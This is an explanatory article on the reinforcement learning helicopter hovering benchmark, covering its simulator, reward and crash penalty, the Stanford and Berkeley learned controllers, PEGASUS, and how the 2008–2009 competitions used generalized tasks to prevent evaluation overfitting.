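# Helicopter Hovering and Other Flight Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning, and the Safety of Learned Controllers

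## What is the helicopter hovering task?

Helicopter hovering is a simulated control problem that researchers use to compare programs that learn to act. The program, usually called the agent, flies a model helicopter for ten minutes and tries to keep it as close as possible to a fixed point in the air. It receives a numerical score for every tenth of a second of flight and has to find out by trial and error which commands bring the best total. This kind of learning is called reinforcement learning (RL). The best-known form of the task comes from an open contest that began in November 2007 and ended with a workshop in Helsinki in July 2008. It was one of six problems entrants could choose from, according to the *Report on the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition*. The organizers also added a wind that differed from one test to the next, and *Neuroevolutionary reinforcement learning for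 generalized helicopter control* (2009) studies this version.

### The four controls

A helicopter's main rotor pushes the aircraft up by blowing air downwards. Most helicopters have four controls. In *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Kim and colleagues describe these controls for the helicopter they flew. Main rotor collective pitch sets the angle of the main rotor's blades. A steeper angle generally gives more thrust, so this control makes the helicopter climb or sink. Two cyclic pitch controls tilt the plane in which the rotor turns, one forwards or backwards and the other left or right, and the helicopter accelerates in the direction of the tilt. Tail rotor collective pitch sets the thrust of the small tail rotor, which turns the nose.

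Turning the main rotor clockwise pushes the body of the helicopter anticlockwise. The tail rotor keeps the body from spinning by blowing air sideways, but this also makes the whole aircraft drift to the left. To cancel the drift, the helicopter has to lean slightly to the right while it hovers.

A pilot also cannot correct one error at a time, because position and orientation take six numbers to describe and there are only four controls. To move a metre to the left, the helicopter must roll left, then roll right to brake. While it leans, part of the thrust that was holding it up points sideways, so it starts to sink unless the pilot also raises the collective.

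### State, action, policy, episode

RL researchers describe a problem like this as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the states the system can be in, the actions the agent can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the agent gains nothing from remembering how the helicopter reached its current state.

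For the helicopter, an action is a setting of the four controls, each a number between −1 and 1. The state is a list of twelve numbers in the competition's task description, which the code repository *heli deep q* reproduces:

- three velocities (forwards, to the right, downwards);
- three distances from the target point, along the same axes;
- three angular rates, meaning how fast the helicopter is turning around each axis;
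- three entries of a quaternion, a compact way of writing down an orientation.

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) also counts twelve dimensions. Other papers on the same simulator count nine, probably because they include only the numbers a controller reads. The competition software came with a simple controller, the baseline policy, whose formulas Hayat prints in *Helicopter Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. These formulas use nine numbers for position, velocity and orientation, and omit the three angular rates. A controller can fly the helicopter without reading the angular rates, but the simulator still tracks them and they affect the score.

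A policy is the rule that turns the state into commands. The baseline policy is a good specimen because one can read it. Its command for the main rotor's collective pitch is

0.0513 × z + 0.1348 × v + 0.23

where z is how far the helicopter has sunk below the target, in metres, and v is how fast it is sinking. With the helicopter at rest on target the command is 0.23, presumably about what it takes to carry the weight. One metre too low, the command rises to 0.28. If the helicopter is then climbing back at 1 m/s, the middle term takes off 0.13, which eases the climb before the aircraft overshoots. The other three commands have the same form, a few numbers from the state, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and the rule for the nose looks only at heading. This policy keeps the helicopter in the air for the full ten minutes, though it hovers poorly. The learned policies are mostly neural networks,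 which combine the same kinds of input in more flexible ways and whose weights come out of the learning.

An episode is one flight. It starts with the helicopter at the target and ends after ten minutes or at a crash, and the agent's score for it is the sum of the rewards at every step. RL problems often include a discount factor, a number γ below 1 that shrinks each reward according to how far in the future it lies. Here γ is 1, so a drift in the ninth minute costs just as much as the same drift in the first. (With γ at 0.99, a common choice elsewhere, an error 1,000 steps ahead would count for about 0.00004 of its size, and an agent would have next to no reason to care whether it was still flying two minutes from now.)

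### What the simulator calculates

The simulator imitates an XCell Tempest, a radio-controlled helicopter. Its equations go back to a model that Pieter Abbeel and colleagues built in 2005 from data recorded on actual flights, as Barreto, Precup and Pineau (2014), in *Practical Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain. There are six equations, one for each velocity and one for each angular rate, and each gives the change over a hundredth of a second. For vertical speed w, the change is

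C × w + g + K × a + D + noise

Here g is the pull of gravity along the helicopter's own vertical axis and a is the collective command. C, K and D are constants derived from the flight data, and the noise is a random number with mean zero that represents everything the equation leaves out. Adding up the changes gives the new velocities and angular rates, and adding those up gives the new position and orientation.

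The equations for forward and sideways speed contain no control term. The cyclic controls change only how fast the helicopter rolls and pitches. The helicopter starts to move horizontally only after it tilts, because part of gravity then acts along its forward or sideways axis. A sideways correction therefore changes angular rate first, then angle, then velocity, and finally position, so an agent that waits for the position error to shrink before easing off does so too late.

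The simulator updates the state 100 times a second, or 60,000 times in a full episode. The agent gives a new command ten times a second, or 6,000 times in an episode, and each command stays in force for ten updates. The controller Ng and colleagues used on a real helicopter chose commands 50 times a second.

A lot can happen to this helicopter in a tenth of a second. Hayat tried an agent that picks its commands at random, and it crashed within two to seven steps, or 0.2 to 0.7 seconds. The helicopter cannot have travelled far in that time, so it most likely tipped over or spun.

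### The reward

At every control step the reward is minus the sum of the squares of the state's numbers:

r = −(s₁² + s₂² + … + s₁₂²)

All twelve are zero when the helicopter sits motionless and level on the target, so the best possible reward is zero and every other reward is negative. Suppose the helicopter hovers steadily, but one metre off along each of the three axes. Each axis adds 1² = 1 to the penalty, which comes to 3 per step and 18,000 over the 6,000 steps of the episode. If it were half a metre off on each axis, the penalty would be 4,500, a quarter as much, because the errors are squared.

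No agent can keep the penalty at zero, even in still air, because the tail rotor pushes the helicopter sideways, as Barreto and colleagues point out. Leaning to counter this push adds little to the penalty, because the formula adds metres, metres per second, radians per second and quaternion entries as if they shared a unit, and quaternion entries are small numbers. A steady lean of ten degrees adds about 0.0076 per step, the same as being nine centimetres out of place. The reward therefore encourages an agent to tilt freely to hold its position.

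This reward is cruder than the one Ng and colleagues wrote for their real helicopter. They weighted the terms to be roughly equal in size and added a penalty for large control movements to keep the flight smooth. The benchmark's reward depends only on the state, so an agent can move the controls from one extreme to the other ten times a second without penalty, as long as the helicopter stays in place.

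### The crash limits and the penalty

An episode ends early if the helicopter crashes. In the simulator, a crash means that one of the quantities in the state has passed a fixed limit, not that the helicopter has hit something. The table gives each limit and the penalty per step that would result from the reward formula if all three axes were at that limit at once.

| Quantity | Limit | Cost per step at the limit |
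|---|---|---|
| Position | 20 m from the target on any axis | 3 × 20² = 1,200 |
| Velocity | 5 m/s on any axis | 3 × 5² = 75 |
| Angular rate | 4π rad/s (two full turns a second) around any axis | 3 × (4π)² ≈ 474 |
| Orientation | π/6 rad (30 degrees) from level flight on the target heading | about 0.07 |
| Total | | about 1,749 |

The angular rates belong in the total because the task description in *heli deep q* makes the reward a function of all twelve numbers. The same description gives the rule for the penalty: a crash costs the most negative reward achievable for all of the time that remained. With 6,000 steps left, that is 6,000 × 1,749, or about 10.5 million. (Count only the nine numbers without angular rates and it comes to 7.65 million, which changes none of what follows.)

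The task needs a crash penalty of this kind because every step of flight earns a negative reward. If a crash merely ended the episode, the highest-scoring policy would be to crash immediately, and the random agent that lasted seven steps would outscore one that hovered for ten minutes a metre off target. Giving the worst possible reward for every remaining step of the episode removes this incentive, since no flight within the limits can score lower per step than a crash.

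The penalty depends heavily on when the helicopter crashes. Halfway through the episode, it is about 5.2 million. With ten steps (one second) left, it is about 17,500, slightly less than the penalty for that steady hover one metre off on every axis. But learning agents that crash tend to do so early in a flight, because a policy that cannot control the helicopter usually fails soon.

The penalty for a crash is far larger than the losses in ordinary flight. One immediate crash loses as many points as 583 complete flights spent one metre off target on each axis, which is sloppy hovering. The neural network that Hayat trained on one of the tasks in the 2014 competition's software settled at a loss of about 0.7 per step, or 4,200 per episode, so an immediate crash equals about 2,500 of its flights. The best agents of 2008 and 2009 lost only a few hundred points in a flight without a crash. At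 a loss of 300 points per flight, which corresponds to staying within about 22 centimetres of the target, one immediate crash equals roughly 35,000 flights.

In the competitions, an agent flew 1,000 episodes in a row on each MDP, and all of them counted, including those in which it was still learning. A cautious agent that loses 5,000 points in every flight would lose 5 million in total. An agent that loses only 300 points in each of 999 flights but crashes at the start of the remaining one would lose about 10.8 million, more than twice as much. The second agent's better flying saves 4,700 points per episode, so it is worth the risk only if the agent crashes less often than about once in 2,200 flights. An agent cannot measure a crash rate that low within 1,000 episodes, so it needs another basis for confidence, such as practice in its own simulator or a policy it already knows to be safe.

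### What the simulator leaves out

The simulation has no ground or obstacles. Under its rules, a helicopter 21 metres above its target has crashed, although a real one would be in no danger there. The limits make more sense as the edge of the region the model covers, since the simulator represents the Tempest only in flight close to hover. Ng and colleagues did something similar, and more openly, in the simulator they built for their own helicopter, where a "crash" was a state for which the program could not work out a prediction from the flight data. A crash carried a fixed penalty of 50,000 points.

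In the 2008 and 2009 versions, the agent also reads the state without sensor error. The only randomness comes from gusts and other disturbances that move the simulated helicopter, and the agent observes that motion exactly. Hayat, working with the 2014 software, describes the observations themselves as noisy, but it is unclear from the plots alone whether the sensor readings were wrong or the helicopter was actually shaking. Hayat tried smoothing the readings with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a true state from noisy measurements. One filter setting made the baseline policy's commands somewhat steadier, but with another the helicopter crashed after about nine seconds, perhaps because heavy smoothing delays the readings.

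A controller on a real helicopter cannot observe the helicopter's state this directly. The helicopter that Ng and colleagues flew estimated its state from accelerometers, gyroscopes, a compass and satellite positioning, while its rotor shook the airframe. Its controls also responded with a delay, so the team added three hidden variables to their model to account for it. The benchmark's six equations have no such delay. They also give each control a single effect, whereas on a real helicopter a change in one control disturbs the others, the blades bend, the engine's speed varies, and air already stirred up by the rotor changes its lift.

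## Why was a helicopter chosen to test learning controllers?

Research teams had been flying real helicopters with learned controllers for about seven years before hovering became a task in the 2008 competition. Helicopters suited this research for two reasons. A hovering helicopter needs constant correction, so faults in a controller show quickly. Learning is also useful because nobody can predict exactly how a helicopter will respond to its controls from its blueprints, and some of this has to be learned from flight data.

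### Why hovering is difficult

*Inverted Autonomous Helicopter Flight Via Reinforcement Learning* (2004) describes helicopters as highly unstable at low speeds. Instability means that a small error grows if nobody corrects it. A hovering helicopter that stays tilted one degree too far to one side accelerates sideways at about 0.17 m/s². Ignoring air resistance, it drifts 8.6 metres in ten seconds and passes the benchmark's 20-metre limit after about fifteen. On a real helicopter, the sideways motion also changes the airflow through the rotor, which rolls the aircraft back past upright, and without a pilot the swings get larger. An aeroplane's tail tends to turn it back into the oncoming air after a gust, but a hovering helicopter has no oncoming air to provide this correction.

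A helicopter has to lean against the sideways push of its tail rotor to hover in place, so levelling it does not solve the problem. On a pilots' forum, NickLappos (2004) put this lean at about 3 degrees. A helicopter that needs 3 degrees of lean but stays level would drift 20 metres in about nine seconds. The direction of the lean depends on which way the main rotor turns. The helicopter in Ng and colleagues' account leans right, while a training text on Navy Flight Manuals describes one that leans left and therefore touches down left skid first. The required lean also changes during flight, because more lift means more torque, which takes more tail thrust to balance and therefore more lean.

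Most corrections have side effects of this kind. The extra torque in a climb swings the helicopter's nose round, and a large turn made with the tail rotor also pushes the aircraft sideways. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) describes a side effect caused by the researchers' own sensors, which moved the helicopter's centre of gravity behind the point where the main rotor lifts, so raising the collective also pitched the nose. Lift also depends on speed. A hovering rotor works in air it has already set moving downwards, which reduces its lift. In faster flight it leaves this air behind and gains lift without any change in the controls.

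Engineers can write equations for many of these effects. But in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) say that no textbook model will accurately predict a helicopter's behaviour from its dimensions and specifications alone, although such models exist for most fixed-wing aircraft. They estimated the constants in their own model from flight data, and it predicted well near level flight. In some aerobatic manoeuvres, however, its predictions of vertical acceleration were wrong by up to 3 g, three times the acceleration of gravity. They attributed these errors mainly to the model's small set of state variables, which left out the moving air around the helicopter and the bending of the blades.

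### Bagnell and Schneider: averaging over models

When a model is learned from data, several candidates usually fit the data about equally well. The common practice was to pick the most likely one and find the best policy for it, as though it were certainly right. Control engineers call this certainty equivalence. In *Autonomous Helicopter Control using Reinforcement Learning Policy Search Methods*, Bagnell and Schneider (2001) instead kept a probability distribution over models and looked for the policy with the best average score across it.

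Suppose ten models fit the data equally well. A bold policy loses 100 points under nine of them, but under the tenth it crashes and loses 10,000. A cautious policy loses 300 points under all ten. A designer who trusts a single model will probably pick one of the nine and choose the bold policy. Averaged over all ten models, the bold policy loses 1,090 points and the cautious one 300, so a designer who uses the average would choose the cautious policy. This requires no separate safety rule, because the penalty for a crash is so large. But averaging only protects against problems that appear in at least one model, so it wouldn't account for a control delay that all ten leave out.

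Bagnell and Schneider used this method for the two cyclic controls, giving each a small neural network with five adjustable weights. The search for good weights used only the scores of the policies it tried, without computing gradients. The controller flew a real helicopter, and they report that it was robust and performed well. Abbeel and colleagues later credited them with sustained autonomous hover. The flight showed that a policy found entirely on learned models could work on a real aircraft, at least for the two controls it covered.

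### Ng and colleagues: building the simulator

Two years later, Ng and colleagues learned a policy for all four controls. Their aircraft was a Yamaha R-50, about 3.6 metres long and able to carry 20 kilograms. A human pilot first flew it for several minutes while they recorded its state and the pilot's commands 50 times a second. They used 339 seconds of the recording, nearly 17,000 samples, to build a model and kept another 140 seconds to test it.

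To simplify the learning problem, the researchers described everything relative to the helicopter. A helicopter that tilts forwards behaves the same way whether it faces north or east, so a program that uses "forwards" and "right" does not have to learn the two cases separately. They also hard-coded relationships already known from physics. For example, position follows from velocity, and roll has no direct effect on forward speed.

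For the rest they used locally weighted linear regression. To predict what the helicopter will do next, the program compares the present state and command, x, with every recorded moment xᵢ, and gives that moment the weight

wᵢ = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

A recorded moment identical to the present one has weight 1, and the weight falls towards zero as the two become less alike. The matrix Σ sets how fast it falls. The program then fits a linear formula to the recorded changes y, in which the similar moments count most:

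β = (XᵀWX)⁻¹XᵀWy

X holds the recorded states and commands, and W holds the weights. The prediction is βᵀx plus random noise, whose size the program estimates from the data. The program repeats the fit for every prediction, so the formula can differ between a steady hover and a climb. If too few recorded states resemble the present one, the inverse in the second equation may not exist. The prediction then fails, which the simulator counted as a crash.

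### The checks before flight

Ng and colleagues put the cost of such a helicopter at about $70,000, and its blade tips move at a significant fraction of the speed of sound. They therefore wanted good reason to believe that a controller that was safe in the simulator would also be safe in flight.

As one check on the model, the researchers ran it for up to a second without correction and compared its predictions with the 140 seconds of test data. A model can be accurate over a fiftieth of a second and still be badly wrong over a full second, because each prediction starts from the previous one, including its errors. The researchers used plots of these comparisons to choose between versions of the model.

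They also worried that the model's errors might not be independent. If the error at each step is random and unrelated to the last, the errors partly cancel, and after 50 steps the total is typically about seven times a single error. If they all point the same way, as they might in a steady wind, the total is 50 times a single error. A simulator that assumed independent errors would then greatly understate how much the helicopter's path could vary. So the team plotted the predicted path with two standard deviations on either side, and checked that the real helicopter rarely strayed outside that range.

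These checks are limited because all the test data came from a human pilot. A learned policy may take the helicopter into states the pilot never reached, where the recordings can't be used to check the model. Counting unfamiliar states as crashes gave some protection by steering the search strongly away from policies that entered them.

### The hand-wired network

The policy was a small neural network. Ng and colleagues decided by simple reasoning which inputs should influence which control, and left only the strengths of the connections to the learning program. The control that tilts the rotor forwards or backwards used three inputs: the forward position error e, the forward speed v and the pitch angle θ. The network combined them in two steps:

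t = w₁ + w₂e + w₃ tanh(w₄e) + w₅v + w₆θ

command = w₇ tanh(w₈t) + w₉t

The function tanh rises steeply near zero and levels off at −1 and 1, so the controller can react firmly to a small error without reacting in proportion to a large one. The speed and angle terms help prevent overshooting, as the speed term does in the baseline policy. Learning means finding good values for w₁ to w₉ and for the corresponding weights of the other controls. This search is much smaller than one over all possible networks, largely because the designers used their knowledge of helicopters. Competitors later evolved the weights of the same network for the benchmark.

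### PEGASUS: replaying the same luck

To find the weights, a program can try a policy in the simulator, change the weights a little and see whether the score improves. The simulated noise makes this comparison unreliable. If one policy is truly 5 points better than another, but noise typically shifts the score of a single flight by 50 points, the average of 30 flights is still off by about 9 points, and the difference between two such averages by about 13. The worse policy will often seem better, and the program will move the weights in the wrong direction.

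Ng and Jordan (2013), in *PEGASUS*, first presented in 2000, remove most of this problem by drawing the random numbers once and using them again for every policy. A simulator usually produces its next state in two stages. It draws a random number p, and then it calculates the new state from the old state s, the action a and p:

s′ = g(s, a, p)

The function g contains no chance at all. If the program draws the whole sequence p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on before the flight, the starting state and the policy determine everything that follows. Ng and Jordan use the word "scenario" for a starting state together with its sequence of random numbers. With m scenarios, the estimated value of a policy π is

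V̂(π) = (1/m) × the sum, over the m scenarios, of the discounted rewards π earns in each

Two policies now face the same disturbances, so a rough scenario lowers both scores and luck affects the comparison much less. The same policy also gets exactly the same score every time. The search therefore becomes a matter of maximizing a fixed function, for which many standard methods exist.

A search through thousands of policies might also settle on one that happens to suit the chosen scenarios and does badly in others. Ng and Jordan prove that, under certain conditions and with enough scenarios, the estimates for all policies in the class will, with high probability, be close to their true values simultaneously. The number of scenarios needed grows only polynomially with the length of the flight that matters, whereas the work required by an earlier method grew exponentially. The simplest version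 of the theorem covers a choice between two actions and requires a class of policies that is not too complex. With continuous controls, like a helicopter's, the guarantee also depends on the simulator's complexity.

The guarantee concerns how close a policy's estimated score is to its true score in the simulator. If the simulator is wrong about the helicopter, a policy can do well in every scenario and still crash outdoors, which is why the checks on the model mattered so much. PEGASUS also works only where the program controls the random numbers, which rules out a real helicopter because nobody can replay a gust of wind.

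Ng and colleagues used 30 scenarios of 35 seconds each, so evaluating each policy took 17.5 minutes of simulated flight. They spread the scenarios over several computers. One version of the search estimated the gradient of the score and adjusted the weights in that direction. Another changed the weights at random and kept any change that raised the score. Both worked well. When they drew new random numbers for each evaluation instead of reusing the same ones, the search failed to find any reasonable controller.

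### What the helicopter did

The learned policy kept the real helicopter stable on its first flight. Ng and colleagues then compared it with their human pilot, whom Yamaha had trained and licensed to fly the R-50. Over about 30 seconds of hovering, the policy held position and velocity more steadily than the pilot did. That is good evidence that the policy worked, but a short comparison with one pilot can't establish much about pilots in general.

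The team then tried three manoeuvres from the most difficult class of a radio-control competition. In one, the helicopter flies in a circle with its nose always towards the centre. To follow a path, the controller hovered at a target that moved along it. Its network had some extra connections and newly learned weights. A helicopter that chases a moving target always lags a little behind it. Penalizing this lag would have pushed the learning program towards more aggressive flying, even when the helicopter was exactly on the path. So the team penalized distance from the path and separately rewarded progress along it.

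Later flights went well beyond hovering. Stanford's project page dates a video of sustained upside-down hovering to December 2003, and videos of repeated flips and rolls to November 2006. For the flips and rolls, Abbeel and colleagues used an XCell Tempest, the model of helicopter the benchmark imitates. Their first controllers tended to switch the controls rapidly between low and high values, and the real helicopter flew poorly. Adding a penalty for changes in the controls made the flying smoother. The benchmark has no such penalty, so an agent could earn a high score with commands that would make a real Tempest fly poorly.

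By 2008 the Stanford helicopters had flown whole airshows and landed without engine power. Abbeel, Coates and Ng taught them by demonstration. An expert pilot flew a manoeuvre about ten times, and the program used roughly the best five attempts to estimate the path the pilot had been aiming for. It also used the recordings to correct its model of the helicopter's motion for that manoeuvre. Teaching a new manoeuvre took less than an hour, and the helicopter often flew it better than the pilot had.

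### Conventional controllers can hover too

None of this proves that hovering requires learning. Ng and colleagues report that an earlier controller for their helicopter, designed by μ-synthesis, flew in simulation but not on the actual aircraft. μ-synthesis aims to keep a system stable for every model within a stated range of error. Preliminary attempts with two related methods had also failed on a similar helicopter. Ng and colleagues take these failures only as a sign of how difficult and subtle the problem is, and warn that they aren't conclusive about any of the methods. They cite a personal communication for the μ-synthesis result, so it is unclear whether the method, the model or the tuning was at fault.

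Their caution was justified, because in the same year La Civita, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2003), in *Integrated Modeling and Robust Control for Full-Envelope Flight of Robotic Helicopters*, reported flight tests of a conventional controller on another R-50, at Carnegie Mellon University. They designed it using H-infinity loop shaping, which limits how far the worst disturbance can push the aircraft off course. The controller flew several high-speed manoeuvres. Abbeel, Coates and Ng credit both La Civita's group and Ng's with sustained hover and accurate flight close to upright.

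The two approaches also overlap. La Civita's group and Ng's both built a model with the help of flight data and then computed a controller from it. The method behind the Stanford flips extends the linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool of control engineering. Although Ng's group used learning, it still chose the network's structure and the terms of the reward by hand.

The hovering task can measure how well a learning program does with little of this help, and how many times it crashes while learning. Because hovering has known solutions, an agent's failure can't be explained by the task being impossible. A high score is much weaker evidence that learning is better than conventional engineering. The competition ranked its entrants against one another, so winning it doesn't show that an entrant would beat a well-tuned H-infinity controller.

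### Taking away the pilot

Development of every Berkeley and Stanford controller began with a human pilot flying the helicopter. For the flips and rolls, the pilot spent about five minutes moving each control back and forth at different speeds, while keeping the helicopter in the air, to record how it responded. When a controller later performed badly, Abbeel and colleagues added the data from its flight, improved their model of the helicopter and tried again, never needing more than three rounds.

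Abbeel and colleagues considered letting the program gather its own data. The best exploration algorithms of the time steered toward states that the model predicted poorly. The team rejected them because such policies are not designed to fly the helicopter well and would invariably crash it.

In the competition, an agent had to fly a helicopter in an unknown wind, without a recording of an expert pilot flying in that wind. It had to collect whatever data it needed during flights that counted towards its score. Random commands collect data far too slowly. Hayat's random agent never lasted more than 0.7 seconds, so it would have to crash at least 484 times to collect the 339 seconds of data that Ng and colleagues used. But one complete ten-minute episode is longer than all of their training and test data together, so an agent that can already stay in the air, even badly, gets plenty of data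 from its first flight.

The baseline policy gave entrants one safe way to start, but it replaced only part of what the pilot had provided. The pilot had also swept the controls back and forth to show how the helicopter responded, which a hovering controller does not do. To learn more, an agent had to fly differently from the known safe policy, which risked a crash.

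## How does the benchmark stop designers from fitting their agent to the test?

An agent needs to explore only what its designers did not find out beforehand. If they know which wind the test will use, they can find a good policy in their own copy of the simulator and submit an agent that follows it from the first episode. That agent will score well without learning anything. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) gives an extreme example from Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Researchers already know the best policy for this task, so a "learning algorithm" that starts with that policy and never changes it would beat every program that actually learns.

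Whiteson and colleagues call this evaluation overfitting. An algorithm does well in the test but badly across the target distribution, the range of conditions the researchers care about. They think the bias is mostly unintentional, but they analyse tests as though designers cared only about the score, because a test that selfish designers can't exploit also protects honest ones from their own bias.

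### Three ways to overfit a hovering test

Data overfitting occurs when a policy suits one particular sample of data and does worse on a fresh sample from the same environment. A hovering policy tuned on fixed gusts, like the 30 scenarios that Ng's group reused, can overfit in this way. Anyone with a simulator can avoid this by testing on newly generated gusts.

Environment overfitting happens when designers tailor the learning method itself to one environment. Suppose the test wind always blows from the north at 4 m/s. The designers try many learning rates, starting weights and ways of describing the state, and keep whatever scores best. Their agent will probably start its first flight leaning north and explore very little. In a south wind it would lean the wrong way and might crash before learning anything. Testing with new gusts doesn't expose the problem, because the gusts are always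 added to the same north wind.

Uncertainty overfitting can occur even when the wind differs from test to test, if the designers know the exact distribution of winds. For example, if they know that no test wind exceeds 5 m/s, they can leave out whatever an agent would need only in stronger winds. Their agent may then fail at a real site with winds of 8 m/s. In Whiteson and colleagues' own hovering example, the people who set the test may have only limited information about typical winds, so their distribution approximates the real one.

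An agent specialized to fly only one type of helicopter is good if its users own only that type. Whiteson and colleagues call this specialization "fitting" and reserve "overfitting" for agents that suit the test so closely that they perform worse on the target distribution.

### Why free simulators make this worse

In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, designers usually have a limited data set. They can't be sure what other data will look like, so they have a reason to build something that works on a range of possible data. But RL researchers often test on simulators that anyone can download and run as often as they like, so designers may have no uncertainty left about the environment by the time of the test.

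Whiteson and colleagues tried 3,024 configurations of each learning method in an experiment of their own. Testing each configuration in one ten-minute flight on a real helicopter would take 21 days of continuous flying per method, and many of the flights would presumably end in a crash. In a simulator, the same search requires only computer time.

*Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2009) argues that overfitting also does more damage in on-line learning than in supervised learning. If a supervised method needs new settings for each problem, its users can usually find them with more computing. An on-line agent has to earn reward while it learns, and searching for new settings means flying with bad ones, so an agent that needs this search has failed at its purpose.

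### Testing on a distribution of environments

The remedy is to test each agent in several environments that its designers cannot predict. Whiteson and colleagues define a generalized environment, which the competitions call a generalized task, as a pair

G = ⟨Θ, μ⟩

Θ is a set of environments and μ is a probability distribution over them. Each θ in Θ is a complete MDP, for example the helicopter in one particular wind. For each trial, the evaluator draws a new θ from μ, and the agent's result is usually its average score over the trials.

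The agent does not observe θ, so it benefits from remembering earlier flights. From how the helicopter drifted in the first flight, it can learn something about the wind in the second. If Θ had only one member, designers could compute the best policy in advance, and the agent would have nothing left to learn. The random gusts would not change this, because no amount of data helps to predict them.

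An evaluator can use G in three ways. In the open procedure, G is public and designers may draw as many practice environments from it as they want. In the secret procedure, G stays hidden, and designers receive only a fixed set of environments drawn from it. In the meta-generalized procedure, the evaluator publishes a distribution over several possible Gs, draws one, and tests the agent on a series of environments from that G.

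| Procedure | Protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Data and environment overfitting | Designers can tailor an agent to G, even where G is unrealistic |
| Secret | Data, environment and uncertainty overfitting | A neutral party must run the tests and keep G hidden |
| Meta-generalized | Data, environment and uncertainty overfitting | The evaluator must define a distribution over Gs and run many more trials |

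Secrecy works for a competition, where all the agents fly at about the same time. It is much harder to maintain for years while researchers compare new methods with old ones, so Whiteson and colleagues recommend the open procedure for that purpose. The secret procedure does have a practical advantage, because the evaluator needs only a collection of realistic environments and does not have to write G down as a formula.

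Two hypothetical airfields show what the meta-generalized procedure adds. One has strong wind on 10% of days and the other on 90%. The evaluator picks an airfield at random and tests the agent there on several days. After three windy days, the agent can be almost certain that it is at the windy airfield, and should put the probability of strong wind on the fourth day at about 90%. If the evaluator instead merged the two airfields into one distribution and drew each day independently, that probability would stay at 50% whatever the weather on the first three days. But even with the meta-generalized procedure, designers can still fit their agent to these two airfields, and the real airfield may resemble neither.

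### Does it make a difference?

Whiteson and colleagues tested the idea on variations of Mountain Car and two other simple problems. They used tile coding, which divides the range of each state variable into cells and learns a value for each cell. Ordinary tile coding requires the range to be set in advance, but an adaptive version stretches its cells whenever a value falls outside the range observed so far. Stretching the cells looks useless in a single environment, because the designers can look up the range.

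The researchers scaled, shifted and distorted the observations differently in each environment. They tuned each method on 25 environments and tested it on 100 new ones. The version that adapted its range did much better than one with a fixed range wide enough for every environment, and roughly matched a "cheater" that was given the correct range each time. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the experiment to favour the adaptive method, so it shows only that this kind of test can detect an advantage that a single environment would hide.

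They also warn that an average can mislead if rewards are on different scales in different environments. One alternative is to count how often one agent beats another in the same environment. For helicopters in different winds, they think the average may be the better measure, since the rewards are comparable and the distribution of winds represents a real uncertainty. The choice matters a great deal when crashes are penalized so heavily. In 2009, an agent that did best in 19 of 20 test runs finished second because it crashed in the other.

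### The competitions from 2006 to 2014

The First Annual Reinforcement Learning Competition, which ended with a workshop in December 2006, followed two smaller contests in the previous two years, according to the workshop's page at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. It included a pentathlon, won by the agent that performed best across five problems. The pentathlon rewarded agents that could handle a range of problems, but the problem sets resembled those of the earlier contests, so entrants could prepare for much of what they would face.

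The *Report on the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition* explains that the organizers redesigned the evaluation to encourage robust learning methods. Whiteson and colleagues, who were among the organizers, developed generalized tasks for this purpose. The helicopter event used the secret procedure, but the organizers and entrants were not fully separate, because Whiteson also co-wrote the paper on the winning entry. The winning team does describe the details of the task as hidden during the competition.

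The 2009 competition used generalized tasks again. The helicopter software for the 2014 competition contained ten tasks, numbered 0 to 9, and Hayat describes their content as unknown. Hayat trained a neural network on task 0 and reported its score on the same task, so the score doesn't show how the network would perform on the other nine. The organizers had tried to replace this kind of single-environment test in 2008.

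Other contests also used hidden environments. For one linked to NeurIPS, AIcrowd announced a ranking based on four public environments and one private one. In the generalization track, the organizers let agents train on only 200 levels of each environment and tested them on the full range of levels.

### The winds of 2008 and 2009

In the 2008 task, GHH-08, the software draws the wind's speed along the x-axis and along the y-axis, each uniformly between −5 and 5 m/s, and keeps both fixed for the whole test run. When both speeds are at their limit, the wind blows diagonally at about 7 m/s. Entrants received ten training MDPs. The organizers then tested each agent in 15 runs of 1,000 episodes, with a new wind for each run, for a total of 2,500 hours of simulated flight.

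The ten training winds do not cover the whole range. A new wind has a 2 in 11 chance of falling outside their span on each axis, and about a one in three chance of doing so on at least one. So about five of the 15 test winds would typically fall slightly outside the range the entrants had practised with.

In GHH-09 the wind changes during the flight. Its speed along an axis is

wind = amp × sin(freq × ts/100 + phase) + center

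where ts counts simulator steps, so ts/100 is the time in seconds. The software draws the four parameters uniformly from these ranges:

- amp, the size of the swing, from −5 to 5 m/s;
- freq, how fast the wind swings, from 0 to 20π radians per second, or up to ten full cycles a second;
- phase, the point in the cycle at which the wind starts, from 0 to 2π;
- center, the speed around which the wind swings, from 0 to 5 m/s.

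With amp = 3, freq = π/2, phase = 0 and center = 2, the wind starts at 2 m/s. After one second the sine is 1 and the wind has risen to 5 m/s. After two seconds the wind is back at 2 m/s, and after three seconds the sine is −1, so the wind blows at 1 m/s in the opposite direction. The cycle takes four seconds, during which the agent gives 40 commands.

Most draws are far faster than this. Half of them exceed five cycles a second, so the agent gets fewer than two commands per cycle and can't counter each swing separately. The strongest possible wind along an axis is 10 m/s, twice the 2008 limit. The 2009 task is narrower in one respect, because the center is never negative. The average wind over a long flight therefore always blows the same way along each axis, whereas in 2008 it could blow either way.

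### Was the distribution wide enough?

GHH-08 prevented designers from winning with one finely tuned policy. The winning team evolved policies for individual training winds and then tested them across all ten, where even the more robust kind did about ten times worse than in the wind it was evolved for. But the task was still too easy, because the team could find policies that never crashed in any of the winds. An agent could therefore experiment in relative safety, and the winning entry only had to choose among ten policies prepared in advance. The team later concluded that the organizers had not generalized the task enough.

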